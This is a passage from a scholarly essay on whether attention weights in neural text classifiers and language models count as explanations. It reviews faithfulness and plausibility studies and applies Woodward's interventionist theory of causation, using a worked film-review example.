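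*Learning to Explain* (2026) goes further in the same direction. It trains a system to turn attention patterns into explanations that match the words people marked, and calls agreement with people a "more principled" standard for high-stakes uses. Jacovi and Goldberg draw the opposite conclusion from their example of the judge, which is also a high-stakes use. The right standard seems to depend less on the stakes than on what the person wants to do with the explanation. A hospital clerk checking a billing code needs a passage in the notes that supports the code, whether or not the model used that passage. An auditor who suspects that the model relies on patients' ethnicity needs a faithful explanation, because one that imitates human reasons could hide that reliance.

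### Degrees of faithfulness

Jacovi and Goldberg also object to treating faithfulness as a yes-or-no property. Any explanation short enough to be useful leaves out information, so they argue it must depart from the model's reasoning on some inputs. Critics can therefore always find a counterexample, and the field accumulates papers showing that one method after another is "not faithful". Jacovi and Goldberg would prefer to ask whether a method is faithful enough for a particular model, task or group of inputs. For example, attention might be faithful enough for film reviews but not for answering questions.

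The argument that departures from faithfulness are inevitable relies on the pigeonhole principle. If there are more reasoning processes than explanations, some processes must share an explanation. This shows that short explanations are incomplete, but an incomplete explanation can still be accurate. For example, "The word 'dreadful' mattered most" could be true of many different computations. A better reason to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree is that the same method can do well on one task and badly on another.

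Measuring faithfulness by degree also has problems. An average can hide the failures that matter, because the method may be wrong on the reviews that prompt someone to ask for an explanation. A single counterexample is still enough to refute a developer's claim that a method is always faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg also left it to others to construct the scale.

*ICE* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) tests an explanation's faithfulness by keeping the 20% of words it ranks highest, removing or replacing the rest, and measuring how much of the original prediction survives. The score is the percentage of random word sets of the same size that the explanation beats. For one Llama model judging how two sentences are logically related, attention scored 86.4% when the other words were deleted and 42.6% when they were replaced with words from other examples. The same explanation therefore looked faithful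 on one version of the test and worse than chance on the other. Most results were more stable. The choice between deletion and replacement moved attention across the paper's threshold for positive evidence in five of 28 combinations of model and dataset.

### How people rate attention maps

The best-known early evidence that attention is plausible comes from a 2018 medical-coding study by Mullenbach and colleagues. One physician looked at 100 codes the model had predicted. For each code, each of four methods selected a snippet of the patient's notes, a four-word phrase with a few words on either side, and the physician marked every snippet that adequately explained the code.

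| How the method chose the snippet | Informative | Highly informative |
|---|---|---|
| Highest attention weight | 46 | 22 |
| Closest match to the code's official description | 48 | 20 |
| Largest coefficients in a simpler model (logistic regression) | 41 | 18 |
| Largest contribution in a network without attention | 36 | 13 |

The description-matching method did about as well as attention, although it did not use the model. It only searched the notes for wording that resembled the code's official description. Mullenbach and colleagues point out that it had an advantage, because they left out the roughly 12% of cases in which it found no match. Even so, a method with no access to the model can get similar ratings, so the ratings cannot be evidence that attention is faithful.

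Some attention maps are not plausible to people. *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models* (2020) reports that an ordinary recurrent classifier put 28.6% of its attention on punctuation in one set of reviews and 34.0% in another. The researchers then trained a version whose vectors differed more from one position to the next, and those figures fell to 3.1% and 13.8%. People preferred the new maps in 72.3% of comparisons on the first set of reviews, and in 99.0% on a simple question-answering task. This does not prove that the old maps were inaccurate. The encoder may have stored a sentence's content in the vector at its full stop, in which case shading the full stop is correct.

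*Does Attention Mechanism Possess the Feature of Human Reading?* (2022) compared the attention weights of sentiment classifiers with records of readers' eye movements. Both favored adjectives, but the readers also concentrated on nouns and adverbs. The overlap might make an attention map easier for people to accept, but a model could attend to the same words as people and still use them differently.

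Medical experts in a more recent study did not find attention maps very helpful. In *User Perception of Attention Visualizations*, Carvallo, Parra and colleagues (2025) asked five experts to sort 1,000 research articles by type of study, such as randomized trials and systematic reviews. A transformer suggested a label for each article, and in some conditions the display also highlighted words in the abstract according to their attention weights. The experts rated the model's predicted probability above 4 out of 5 for helpfulness on average, but average ratings for the highlighted words peaked at around 3.

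The experts' ratings also depended on how the weights were displayed. For systematic reviews, they gave shaded backgrounds an average of 2.58 and bars under the words 1.75, although bars show the exact values more clearly. All the displays used weights computed in the same way from the same model, so a difference in faithfulness can hardly explain the gap. With only five participants, the study is better evidence that presentation matters than that attention maps are unhelpful in general.

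### Measuring both properties together

To find out whether plausible explanations also tend to be faithful, researchers have to measure both properties on the same models. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, made this easier by collecting seven datasets in which people had marked the passages that support each answer. They call such passages rationales. Agreement with these marks measures plausibility, and two further formulas measure faithfulness. Let m(x) be the probability that the model gives to its chosen label on the full input x, and let r be the words that the explanation selects:

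comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)

sufficiency = m(x) − m(r alone)

If the model relied on the selected words, removing them should lower its confidence, so a high comprehensiveness score is good. Keeping only those words should preserve its confidence, so a low sufficiency score is good. For "plot was dreadful", the classifier gives "negative" a probability of 0.63. Assuming again that the remaining vectors stay the same when a word is removed, the scores for two possible one-word explanations are:

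| Selected word | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| plot | −0.19 | 0.16 |
| dreadful | 0.15 | −0.25 |

"Plot" has the highest attention weight but does badly on both measures. Removing it makes the classifier more confident that the review is negative, and the classifier would call the review positive if "plot" were the only word it was given.

For methods that give every word a score, DeYoung and colleagues removed the top-scoring 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words and averaged the results. They compared attention with random scores and with LIME, which repeatedly alters the input and fits a simple model to the changes in output. In the table below, human agreement is higher when a method ranks the words that people marked above the others, and its maximum is 1.

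| Dataset | Method | Agreement with people | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence Inference (results of clinical trials) | Attention | 0.506 | −0.002 |
| | LIME | 0.014 | 0.006 |
| | Random | 0.014 | −0.001 |
| CoS-E (commonsense questions) | Attention | 0.606 | 0.080 |
| | LIME | 0.544 | 0.223 |
| | Random | 0.594 | 0.072 |

On the clinical trials, attention agreed with people far more than random scores did, but removing the words it scored highest did not change the model's confidence. On the commonsense questions, LIME found words that mattered much more to the model, yet it agreed with people less than random scores did. The model for clinical trials performed poorly, which makes its results harder to interpret, but LIME had higher comprehensiveness than attention on all seven datasets. Comprehensiveness may favor LIME, since both work by altering the input. Ju and colleagues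 later showed that they could make any of three explanation methods score best by choosing how to alter the words.

DeYoung and colleagues also mention models that other researchers deliberately built so that their attention maps mislead people about what the models rely on. They put more trust in models that select a passage and pass only that passage to a classifier, and they count these as faithful by construction. Jacovi and Goldberg would still want a test, because they regard "inherently interpretable" as a claim that needs checking. They have a point, because knowing that the classifier saw only one passage does not show which words in the passage it used.

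Newer results also suggest that faithfulness and plausibility are separate. Basu and Chakraborty compared their faithfulness scores with human-marked words for three language models, using about 400 examples for each, and found correlations below 0.04 in absolute value. The samples were large enough to detect only correlations of about 0.14 or more, so they could have missed a weak relationship, but they would very probably have found a strong one if it existed on that task.

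When people disagree a lot about which text is relevant, a plausibility score depends heavily on whom the researchers ask. For *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026), four people marked the relevant text in examples from several datasets. They agreed closely on one dataset, moderately on two others, and generally not much on the rest, though they had only three examples per dataset in common.

Developers do not have to choose between faithfulness and plausibility. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found that human raters judged more faithful written explanations to be generally less redundant and more helpful. But it also found that chain-of-thought explanations, in which a model writes out its reasoning step by step, can score better on faithfulness tests without being more plausible to people.

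## Making a difference to the output

The comprehensiveness score rests on the assumption that whatever explains an output must make a difference to it. James Woodward's theory of causal explanation develops this idea, and much of the experimental work on attention since 2019 in effect applies it.

### What if things had been different?

Woodward (2000) requires an explanation to show how the outcome would change if someone changed the factor that is supposed to explain it. By this test, a fall in air pressure can explain a storm, but a barometer's reading can't. Nobody can raise the pressure over a whole region, but the explanation only has to be right about what would happen if somebody did. In *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's Variables Problem*, Franklin-Hall (2016) summarizes the idea as the claim that causal information explains because it answers "what-if-things-had-been-different"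 questions.

Hitchcock and Woodward added two conditions in 2003. The values that an explanation cites must be at least approximately true of the case, and the generalization that connects those values to what is being explained must still hold under some interventions that change them. The generalization doesn't have to be a law, and it can fail in other systems of the same type, so an explanation of one film-review classifier doesn't have to be true of every classifier.

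The formula for the attention layer meets these conditions, because anyone who has the weights and the word scores can calculate what the total would have been with other weights. A heat map shows only the weights, so a reader who sees 0.6 on "plot" cannot work out from the map alone what the model would have done with 0.2 there.

A factor is a difference-maker if intervening to change it would change the output. The word "dreadful", the vector at its position and the weight on that vector could all make a difference to the same verdict. According to Franklin-Hall, the early versions of Woodward's account give no reason to think that explanations at one level are better than those at another. An experimenter therefore has to specify whether she is testing the word, by deleting it, or the weights, by reassigning them. Heat maps blur this distinction because they present weights as evidence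 for a claim about words.

### Erasing words from "plot was dreadful"

In the running example, "plot", "was" and "dreadful" have weights of 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3 and word scores of 0.1, 0 and −2.0, for a total of −0.54. Erasing a word at the attention layer means setting its weight to zero and rescaling the other weights to sum to 1. Without "plot", the weight on "dreadful" rises to 0.75 and the total falls to −1.5.

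| Word erased | Its attention weight | New total | New probability of "positive" | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | −0.54 | 0.37 | Negative |
| plot | 0.6 | −1.5 | 0.18 | Negative |
| was | 0.1 | −0.6 | 0.35 | Negative |
| dreadful | 0.3 | 0.086 | 0.52 | Positive |

Only the erasure of "dreadful" changes the class, so the word with the most attention is not the difference-maker for the verdict.

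"Plot" does make a difference to the probability, however, and a slightly larger one than "dreadful". If T is the original total, erasing a word with weight α and word score w changes the total by

α(T − w) / (1 − α)

A word's effect depends on its weight and on how far its score is from the weighted average. "Plot" matters because it dilutes the effect of "dreadful". This explains why the output is 0.37 rather than 0.18, but not why it is negative rather than positive. A measure of the size of a change that ignores its direction would rank "plot" first.

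### Correlation with gradients and leave-one-out scores

Jain and Wallace compared attention weights with two measures that ignore the direction of a change in the output. For the leave-one-out score, they deleted a word from the input, reran the model and recorded how far the output probabilities moved. The second measure was the gradient, which is how fast the output changes in response to a very small change in a word's input. They computed it with the attention weights held fixed and took its absolute value.

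They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which compares two rankings one pair of words at a time. If the rankings put C pairs in the same order and D pairs in opposite orders, then, ignoring ties,

τ = (C − D) / (C + D)

A τ of 1 means the rankings are identical, 0 means they agree no more often than chance, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other. In "plot was dreadful", the weights rank the words in the order plot, dreadful, was. The sizes of the contributions (weight times word score) give the order dreadful, plot, was. The two rankings agree on two pairs out of three, so τ is 1/3. The leave-one-out changes in the table give the same order as the weights, so τ is 1 for that comparison, even though the top word does not decide the class.

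Jain and Wallace ran the comparison with a recurrent encoder and with what they called an averaging encoder, which computes each position's vector from the word at that position alone. The table gives the average τ between the attention weights and each measure, with a range where the classes differed.

| Dataset | Gradients, recurrent encoder | Gradients, averaging encoder | Leave-one-out, recurrent encoder |
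|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB (film reviews) | 0.37 | 0.65–0.66 | 0.30–0.31 |
| 20 Newsgroups (baseball or hockey) | 0.08–0.13 | 0.65–0.66 | 0.05–0.14 |
| Diabetes (hospital notes) | 0.38–0.47 | 0.68 | 0.38–0.44 |
| CNN (questions about news articles) | 0.20 | 0.48 | 0.16 |

A τ of 0.37 means that the two rankings agree on about 68% of pairs, and a τ of 0.08 means 54%, compared with 50% by chance. Jain and Wallace suspect that agreement is low because the recurrent encoder lets every word influence every vector.

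Some of the averaging encoder's advantage follows from how the gradients were computed. With the weights held fixed and each vector depending on only one word, the gradient for a word is its attention weight multiplied by the sensitivity of its word score, so the weight is compared with a quantity that already includes it as a factor. But leave-one-out scores, which do not hold the weights fixed, also agreed much better with attention under the averaging encoder, by about 0.375 on average. A word's weight is a better guide to its influence when the word's vector contains no information from neighboring words.

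One objection is that most words in a long text hardly matter, and if their order is more or less arbitrary, it will pull τ toward zero. The average IMDB review in these experiments has 179 words. Jain and Wallace accept this weakness of the measure, but reply that the same noise should have lowered the agreement between gradients and leave-one-out scores. Those two agreed with each other considerably better than attention agreed with either on all but one dataset. The averaging encoder's rankings also included the same unimportant words. Noise is therefore unlikely to explain the whole result. But Jain and Wallace concede that attention may still agree well with the other measures about the top few words, which are the ones a reader of a heat map notices.

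### What each measure leaves out

Lopardo and colleagues derived formulas that show why the measures disagree even in a very simple model. Their classifier has one attention layer and a linear output, with no recurrent encoder. For a single attention head, their formula for the gradient at a word with weight α and word score w reduces to

gradient = α [a + (w − T) b]

T is again the total. The vector a describes how a change in the word's vector affects the output through the word's value, and b describes how the change affects the word's own similarity score, and so its weight. a and b are the same for every word in the text. Since α multiplies the whole expression, gradients and attention weights tend to be correlated. But the gradient also depends on the word score and on how the final layer uses the value, neither of which is part of the weight.

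LIME also has a simple formula here. For a long text with no repeated words, the LIME score of a word is approximately

1.5 (αw − α′w′)

where α′ and w′ are the weight and word score of the placeholder that LIME substitutes for a removed word. If the placeholder contributes nothing, this is 1.5 times the word's contribution. A three-word review is far too short for the approximation, but the invented numbers show the pattern: "dreadful" would get −0.90 and "plot" 0.09. LIME would thus recover the direction of each word's effect, which the weight lacks. It would also give a score near zero to a heavily weighted word whose value the final layer ignores.

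Lopardo and colleagues conclude that gradients and LIME give more insight than attention weights, but their formulas show only that the three quantities differ. Woodward's requirement gives a reason to prefer LIME, because LIME scores estimate the effect of removing a word, while an attention weight does not estimate the effect of any change. The derivation covers only one layer, and Lopardo and colleagues warn that the correlation between gradients and weights may not hold in deeper models.

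### Low correlation without a ground truth

If two rankings of the same words disagree, they cannot both be right about a single quantity, but the disagreement does not show which is wrong. Jain and Wallace say they do not regard gradients or leave-one-out scores as the ground truth, and that how strong the correlation should be is subjective. Wiegreffe and Pinter, who dispute much of the rest of the paper, found this part convincing. According to Lopardo and colleagues, a 2021 paper by Neely and colleagues was more skeptical, arguing that agreement between explanation methods should not count as a test of any of them without a proper ground truth.

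Jain and Wallace's best evidence is that gradients and leave-one-out scores agree with each other more than either agrees with attention weights. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because gradients and leave-one-out scores both measure how the output responds to a change in an input word, and they could agree for that reason alone. Still, someone who reads an attention heat map as a statement about words is asking about this kind of response, so the comparison is a fair test of that reading, even if it is unfair to someone who uses attention weights only to see where a layer read from.

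Later work gives another reason not to treat gradients as the standard. Basu and Chakraborty tested both gradient and attention rankings in seven language models. When they tested the rankings by deleting words, the rankings did worse than random sets of words in 18 of 56 combinations of model, dataset and method, and most of those 18 used gradients. The gradient rankings often put a function word such as "a" at the top. On short sentences from film reviews, attention beat gradients in all seven models. Where attention does better, a low correlation with gradients would hardly count against it. But for one Llama model judging how two sentences are related, gradients beat 97.2% of random sets and attention beat 85.2%.

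### Shuffling the weights

Jain and Wallace also randomly reassigned each input's attention weights among the positions 100 times, keeping the vectors unchanged, and recorded the median change in the output. For the scathing review containing "what a waste of time", the median change in probability was 0.006. For many inputs where one position had a large weight, shuffling the weights still made little difference to the output.

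"Plot was dreadful" behaves similarly. There are six ways to assign its three weights to its three words, and the totals range from −1.19 to −0.14. The probability of a positive review varies between 0.23 and 0.47, so the class is always negative. None of the words has a score high enough to outweigh "dreadful", even when "dreadful" has the smallest weight. A recurrent encoder can make the weights matter even less by spreading the evidence so evenly that every position has about the same word score. Any set of weights then gives about the same total.

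The exception was the diabetes dataset, where the model predicts from a patient's discharge notes whether they carry the code for diabetes. When the answer was yes, shuffling the weights changed the prediction a great deal. Jain and Wallace conjecture that a few words are very reliable signs of the disease, and that the prediction changes when weight moves away from them. Notes without the code contain no such words. The weights can therefore make a difference to one answer but not the other, even in the same model.

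A small median shows that at least half of the shuffles had little effect, but the others could have had large effects.

### Erasing one weight, then many

In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Sofia Serrano and Noah Smith set weights to zero and rescaled the rest, as in the example above. Their models sorted questions by topic or predicted the ratings of reviews, with either five or ten classes. Some models had a single attention layer over words, while others had a second layer over sentences, where the experiments erased sentences.

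The first test compared the position with the highest attention weight to another chosen at random. Erasing the top position usually had the larger effect on the output, and where it did not, the two weights tended to be close. This is some evidence that attention weights reflect how much a position affects the output. But in many cases the two effects were nearly equal even when the weights differed by 0.4. In the recurrent models with attention over sentences, neither erasure changed the predicted class in 84.2% to 89.6% of texts, depending on the dataset. In another 7.6% to 12.2%, erasing the top sentence changed the class but erasing the random one did not.

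Serrano and Smith then erased positions cumulatively, starting from the top of a ranking, until the predicted class changed. A good ranking should require few erasures. They compared ranking by attention weight with a random ranking, a ranking by the gradient of the chosen class's probability with respect to each weight, and a ranking by the product of gradient and weight. In 10 of their 16 models with encoders, the gradient ranking required fewer erasures than the attention ranking for more than half of the texts. In all 16, it required fewer erasures at least 1.6 times as often as it required more.

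These results show that the attention ranking often fails to find the smallest set of positions on which the decision depends. They do not show that the gradient ranking finds it, and Serrano and Smith do not claim that it does, because checking every possible set would take far too long. The gradient ranking also has a built-in advantage because it accounts for the direction of each word's influence. For "plot was dreadful", it would rank "dreadful" first, and erasing that one word would change the class. The attention ranking starts with "plot", whose removal makes the review look more negative. Serrano and Smith acknowledge that attention might do better if importance were defined more broadly, as influence toward any class.

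The encoder mattered here too. With recurrent encoders, the experimenters often had to erase a large share of the words before the predicted class changed, even though most attention weights in a long text are tiny. With convolutional encoders, which mix each word only with its close neighbors, they had to erase far fewer. Without an encoder the number fell further, and choosing words by attention weight worked about as well as choosing them by gradient, or better. This agrees with Jain and Wallace's finding about the averaging encoder, which came from a different method and mostly different data.

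### Replacing the weights with a plain average

Wiegreffe and Pinter tested whether the models needed attention by training versions of the classifiers that gave every position the same weight. They compared these with the ordinary models using the F1 score, a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1.

| Dataset | Learned weights | Equal weights | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.069 |
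| Anemia (acute or chronic) | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.039 |
| IMDB | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.023 |
| SST (sentences from film reviews) | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.009 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 0.942 | 0.934 | 0.008 |
| AG News (business or world news) | 0.964 | 0.960 | 0.004 |

Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it" and dropped the two news datasets from their later experiments. They argued that Jain and Wallace's results for those datasets are not evidence against attention, because the task didn't require it. The figures fit the other experiments reasonably well. Using equal weights reduced performance most on the diabetes data, where shuffling also had its clearest effect, and very little on 20 Newsgroups, where the correlations were lowest.

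But the slogan conflates what a task needs with what a model uses. The model with equal weights was trained with them, so its encoder could learn to do work that attention does in the ordinary model. The ordinary model may still depend on its learned weights for a particular verdict, even if a differently trained model would have managed without them. The experiment shows how accurate a type of model would be over a whole dataset if it were trained with equal weights. Testing whether the learned weights made a difference to one output would require equalizing them in the trained model and running it again. For "plot was dreadful", that would barely change the probability, as the comparison with a plain average showed. This leaves open whether such an intervention is a fair test.

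### When several words each suffice

Serrano and Smith were surprised that erasing the top sentence so rarely changed the class. They suggest that the evidence is often spread over a text. For example, a question about sport might mention sport in several sentences, any one of which would be enough to classify the question correctly. Philosophers call this overdetermination, and it is a long-standing problem for theories that define causes by the difference they make.

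*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) applies the problem to neural networks and begins with a standard example. Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and the bottle shatters. If either had not thrown, the other's rock would still have broken it. Neither throw makes a difference on its own, but it would be absurd to conclude that neither broke the bottle.

The film-review classifier can produce the same puzzle. Suppose a review reads "dreadful tedious plot", with weights of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 and word scores of −2.0, −2.0 and 0.1, so the weighted total is −1.58. We again assume that removing a word doesn't change the remaining vectors.

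| Words erased | New total | New probability of "positive" |
|---|---|---|
| None | −1.58 | 0.17 |
| dreadful | −1.30 | 0.21 |
| tedious | −1.30 | 0.21 |
| plot | −2.00 | 0.12 |
| dreadful and tedious | 0.10 | 0.52 |

Erasing either harsh word leaves the review negative, and only erasing both changes the class. The leave-one-out scores are misleading here because they rank "plot", the one neutral word, first, with an effect of about 0.05 against 0.04 for the harsh words. The attention weights correctly rank the two harsh words first. The correlation between the attention weights and the leave-one-out scores would be negative for this review because leave-one-out misranks the words.

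A related case is preemption, where one cause produces an effect and another would produce it if the first were absent. Some transformers have backup heads, which take over a task when researchers disable the head that normally does it. Disabling only the backup head does not change the output, so an experimenter who tests one component at a time would miss it.

Mueller recommends two remedies. One is to intervene on sets of components, as Serrano and Smith did with cumulative erasure. Even a 30-word review has more than a billion sets of words, too many to test them all, so the result depends on which sets the experimenter chooses. The other remedy is to add a factor where it was absent as well as remove it where it was present. Given only "plot", the classifier's total is 0.10. Adding either "dreadful" or "tedious" alone lowers it to −1.30, so each word passes this test, although both failed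 the single-erasure test. Woodward's requirement allows both remedies, because a what-if question can concern several changes at once or a different starting point.

It is uncertain how much overdetermination distorts the attention experiments. Mueller notes that causes in a network usually add up, so each has some measurable effect, and that nobody had yet demonstrated true simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. In the example, erasing one harsh word changed the probability slightly. The problem returns when researchers dismiss any effect too small to cross a threshold, such as a change of class. This most affects Serrano and Smith's single-weight results and any claim that a word did not matter because removing it left the class unchanged. It affects the shuffling test less, because that test changes many weights together.

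### Difference-making in transformers

Most of the experiments on large language models test an explanation by removing parts of the input. Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, did this with Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models that wrote out several steps before answering. They removed sentences from the prompt in order of importance and measured how quickly the probability of the original output fell. A lower score means that the probability fell faster and the ranking was therefore better.

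One of their methods multiplied attention, summed over all layers and heads, by integrated gradients, which average the gradient along a path from a blank input to the real one. For the larger Llama model on questions that need several facts, this method scored 0.470 (lower is better). Integrated gradients alone scored 0.474, so attention added almost nothing. A method that replaced each sentence with a blank marker and measured the effect scored 0.341. It also did better in most of the other comparisons, though not for the smallest Llama model on arithmetic problems. But it had an advantage because the test used the same marker.

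Walker and Ewetz also point out that a prompt sentence can affect the final answer through the steps the model writes in between. Methods that measure only the prompt's direct influence on the answer miss this indirect influence. When they traced influence through the intermediate steps as well, the scores improved for every method they tried. A heat map of the weights from the final answer to the prompt also misses indirect influence, since the model may have read a crucial number ten sentences earlier and copied it into its working.

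Attention predicts the effects of removing parts of the input much better when researchers learn how much weight to give each head. In *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) gave each head in a language model a coefficient and scored each part of the input by the weighted sum of the attention it received from all the heads. To set the coefficients, they took 2,000 examples, removed random parts of each one 32 times, and fitted the scores to the resulting changes in the probability of the output. On new examples, without further removals, the scores predicted the effects of removal about as well as methods that run dozens of removals for every example.

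A simple average over heads was far less reliable, especially for Phi-3.5-mini. When that model answered a question about the shortest field goal in a football game, one head put high weight on the distances of the three field goals, while others put theirs on apparently unrelated text. A user who had only the attention weights would not know which head to rely on. Cohen-Wang and colleagues could tell because they had intervened on the input.

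Their result changes the role of attention in the explanation. The scores estimate the effects of changing the input, such as whether the model would still have given its answer without a particular sentence. On Woodward's account, the sentence explains the answer, and the attention weights are a means of estimating its effect. *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026) uses the same approach for a model that reasons about images, with one attention feature per head, or 1,152 in a model with 32 layers of 36 heads. It takes the features only from cases in which the model answered correctly, so the estimator might be less accurate for wrong answers, which are often the ones that people want explained.

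Unlike these studies, *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, by Sagar Dangal and Manoj Shakya, changes the attention weights themselves. In every head, they added a constant to the similarity scores of function words and punctuation, such as "the", "of" and commas, which raised the average attention to these tokens by 16% to 24%. This had no effect on how well GPT-2 and a small Llama model used earlier context. A larger Llama model seemed to get slightly worse, and the effects on a fourth model, OPT, roughly canceled out.

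The words themselves did matter in some of the same models. Replacing the prepositions before a target word lowered the probability that OPT gave to that word by 0.088 on average, and at 16 of 21 distances this was a larger drop than from replacing the same number of other words. Dangal and Shakya infer that function words contribute through the content of their vectors and not through the amount of attention they receive. The evidence for the second half of that claim is weaker, because they confirmed the rise in attention only between positions five tokens apart, but the tests that showed no effect used distances of 40 to 90 tokens. They also ran the Llama models with only two random seeds. The rise was small, from 0.0113 to 0.0131 in OPT, so a larger change in attention might still have made a difference.

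## Which interventions are fair tests

Many experiments, from the shuffling and erasure of 2019 to the added bias toward function words in 2026, overrode the attention weights from outside and recorded the effect on the output. Critics object that the model computes these weights from the words, using components trained to work together, so overriding them may reveal little about how the model ordinarily produces its outputs. Whether the objection succeeds depends on what counts as a proper intervention.

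### What makes a change surgical

To test whether a barometer's reading causes storms, an experimenter has to change the reading independently of the air pressure. In an example from Woodward (2000), *Explanation and Invariance in the Special Sciences*, the experimenter chooses a high or low reading with a random number generator and drives a nail through the dial to keep it there. If storms come equally often with either reading, the reading doesn't cause them.

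The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability*, which Woodward also wrote, gives four conditions for an intervention on X that tests whether X affects Y:

- The intervention alone sets X, so that X's usual causes no longer affect it.
- The intervention does not affect Y by a route that bypasses X. A drug trial breaks this condition if patients recover because they know they are getting treatment.
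- Nothing that affects Y by another route also causes the intervention. An experimenter who watched the air pressure and moved the needle to match would break this one.
- Other causes of Y keep their values, except those on the path from the intervention through X to Y.

A change that meets these conditions is "surgical", meaning that if Y changes, it changes only because X did. The exception in the last condition matters a great deal for neural networks. In Woodward's example, a drug cures a disease by killing a bacterium. The bacterium's death is itself a cause of recovery, and the drug brings it about, but the trial is still fair because killing the bacterium is how the drug works.

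A model with a single attention layer meets the conditions easily. A program can replace the weights 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3 in "plot was dreadful" without changing any vector. It can also run the same review with and without the change, whereas a doctor cannot both give a patient a drug and withhold it. Jain and Wallace also searched for alternative weights by computer. The weights found this way depend on the review's vectors, but the vectors are identical in both runs, so they cannot cause any difference between the outputs.

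### The argument that attention cannot explain causally

Grimsley and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion from the same theory. Their argument has three premises:

1. A causal explanation requires surgical interventions, which hold the other relevant variables fixed.
2. Attention weights depend on the layers before them, and the 2019 experiments held only some of the model's variables fixed.
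3. Those experiments were therefore not surgical, and researchers cannot intervene surgically on attention in such models at all.

"Why Attention is Not Explanation: Surgical Intervention and Causal Reasoning about Neural Models" concludes that attention weights cannot causally explain a model's output. It agrees with Jain and Wallace that attention is not explanation but rejects their reason, because counterintuitive weights might still be causally connected to the output, and an explanation can be counterintuitive without being wrong.

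To illustrate the first premise, Grimsley and colleagues draw a diagram in which a variable D affects a variable H only through other variables. If an experimenter held those other variables fixed, changing D would not affect H. They infer that no surgical intervention could explain the relationship between D and H. But the variables between D and H are exactly the ones that the last of the four conditions allows to change. If the experimenter had to hold them fixed, a drug that works by killing bacteria could never count as a cause of recovery.

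The stricter requirement comes from the definition of a *direct* cause. Baumgartner, in *The Logical Form of Interventionism*, quotes the definition from Woodward's 2003 book, which requires that some possible intervention on X change Y while every other variable under study stays fixed. D fails that test, so it is not a direct cause of H, but it can still be an indirect one. Baumgartner also finds that Woodward's writings differ on cases where the other variables cannot be held fixed. In the 2003 book, the claim of direct causation is then false, while in a later paper it has no clear meaning. These cases don't arise in a neural network, because a program can hold any intermediate value fixed.

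The second premise is true, but it doesn't support the third. The barometer's reading also depended on something earlier, the air pressure, until the nail went in, and the nail was an intervention because it cut that dependence. Grimsley and colleagues say that explanation is impossible unless researchers can manipulate or hold constant all the relevant variables, but researchers can do this more fully with neural networks than in almost any other science.

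A causal explanation can hold even if a surgical change is physically impossible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that there may be no way to surgically change the moon's pull on the tides, because any object massive enough to move the moon might also pull on the oceans. We can still say the moon causes the tides, because Newton's theory reliably predicts what a surgical change would do. Similarly, the formula for an attention layer reliably predicts what a surgical change to its weights would do.

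A narrower version of the argument holds. The vector at "dreadful" determines both the weight on that position and its word score. Replacing the word would change both, but overriding the weight changes only the weight, so experiments on weights cannot show whether the word mattered. Grimsley and colleagues also argue that explanation becomes impossible once a causal chain has more variables than a person can track. That seems to limit only how much of the chain an explanation can include. For example, a drug can explain a recovery even if nobody could follow every chemical reaction in between.

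In a transformer, overriding the attention weights in an early layer changes the vectors in later layers, and therefore the attention weights there too. An experimenter has to decide whether to let the later weights change. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) covers both options in a test that hides words from a language model. In one version, the model recomputes its attention weights after the words are hidden. In the other, it keeps the weights from the full text, so the output changes mainly because the words' content is missing. Both versions are legitimate, but they measure different effects.

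### Weights that no trained model computed

Under the heading "Attention Distribution is not a Primitive", Wiegreffe and Pinter object that Jain and Wallace detached the attention weights from the part of the model that computes them. That part has its own parameters, which were trained together with the rest of the model. Jain and Wallace looked for alternative weights separately for each input and did not show that any trained model would produce them, so Wiegreffe and Pinter do not accept these alternatives as equally plausible explanations.

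Wiegreffe and Pinter object to surgical intervention itself, because it cuts the link that made the weights seem explanatory, namely that the model had learned to attend to those words. Grimsley and colleagues present this objection as an implicit version of their own argument, but it is closer to the reverse, since they object that the experiments were not surgical.

Cutting that link is acceptable by Woodward's standard. We can learn about ordinary barometers by nailing one's dial in place, even though no weather station uses a barometer like that. Likewise, the detached test shows whether different weights would have caused a different output, given the vectors that the encoder produced for this review. For "plot was dreadful", reassigning the weights changes the probability but never the verdict. That is a fact about the original model, even though the original model would never have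 assigned the weights that way.

Wiegreffe and Pinter ask whether a model could *learn* to attend to different words and still give the same outputs. Detached weights can't show this, so they trained rival models. But a rival model has its own encoder and vectors, so its behavior doesn't show whether the weights mattered to a particular verdict in the original model. The detached test is the right one for that question.

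### Internal states the model never meets

Wiegreffe and Pinter also say that detaching the weights degrades the model, which raises a separate problem. The later parts of a network learned to process the internal states that the earlier parts produce. If an experimenter creates a state unlike any of these, called an off-distribution state, a strange output may show only how the network reacts to such states. Even a perfectly surgical intervention can produce an off-distribution state, because the four conditions do not limit how unusual the new value may be.

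The danger is small in the film-review classifier because the total is a weighted average of the word scores. For "plot was dreadful", no set of weights could push the total below −2.0 or above 0.1. In a transformer, there are no such guaranteed limits, because the altered vector goes through many further layers that do much more than take averages.

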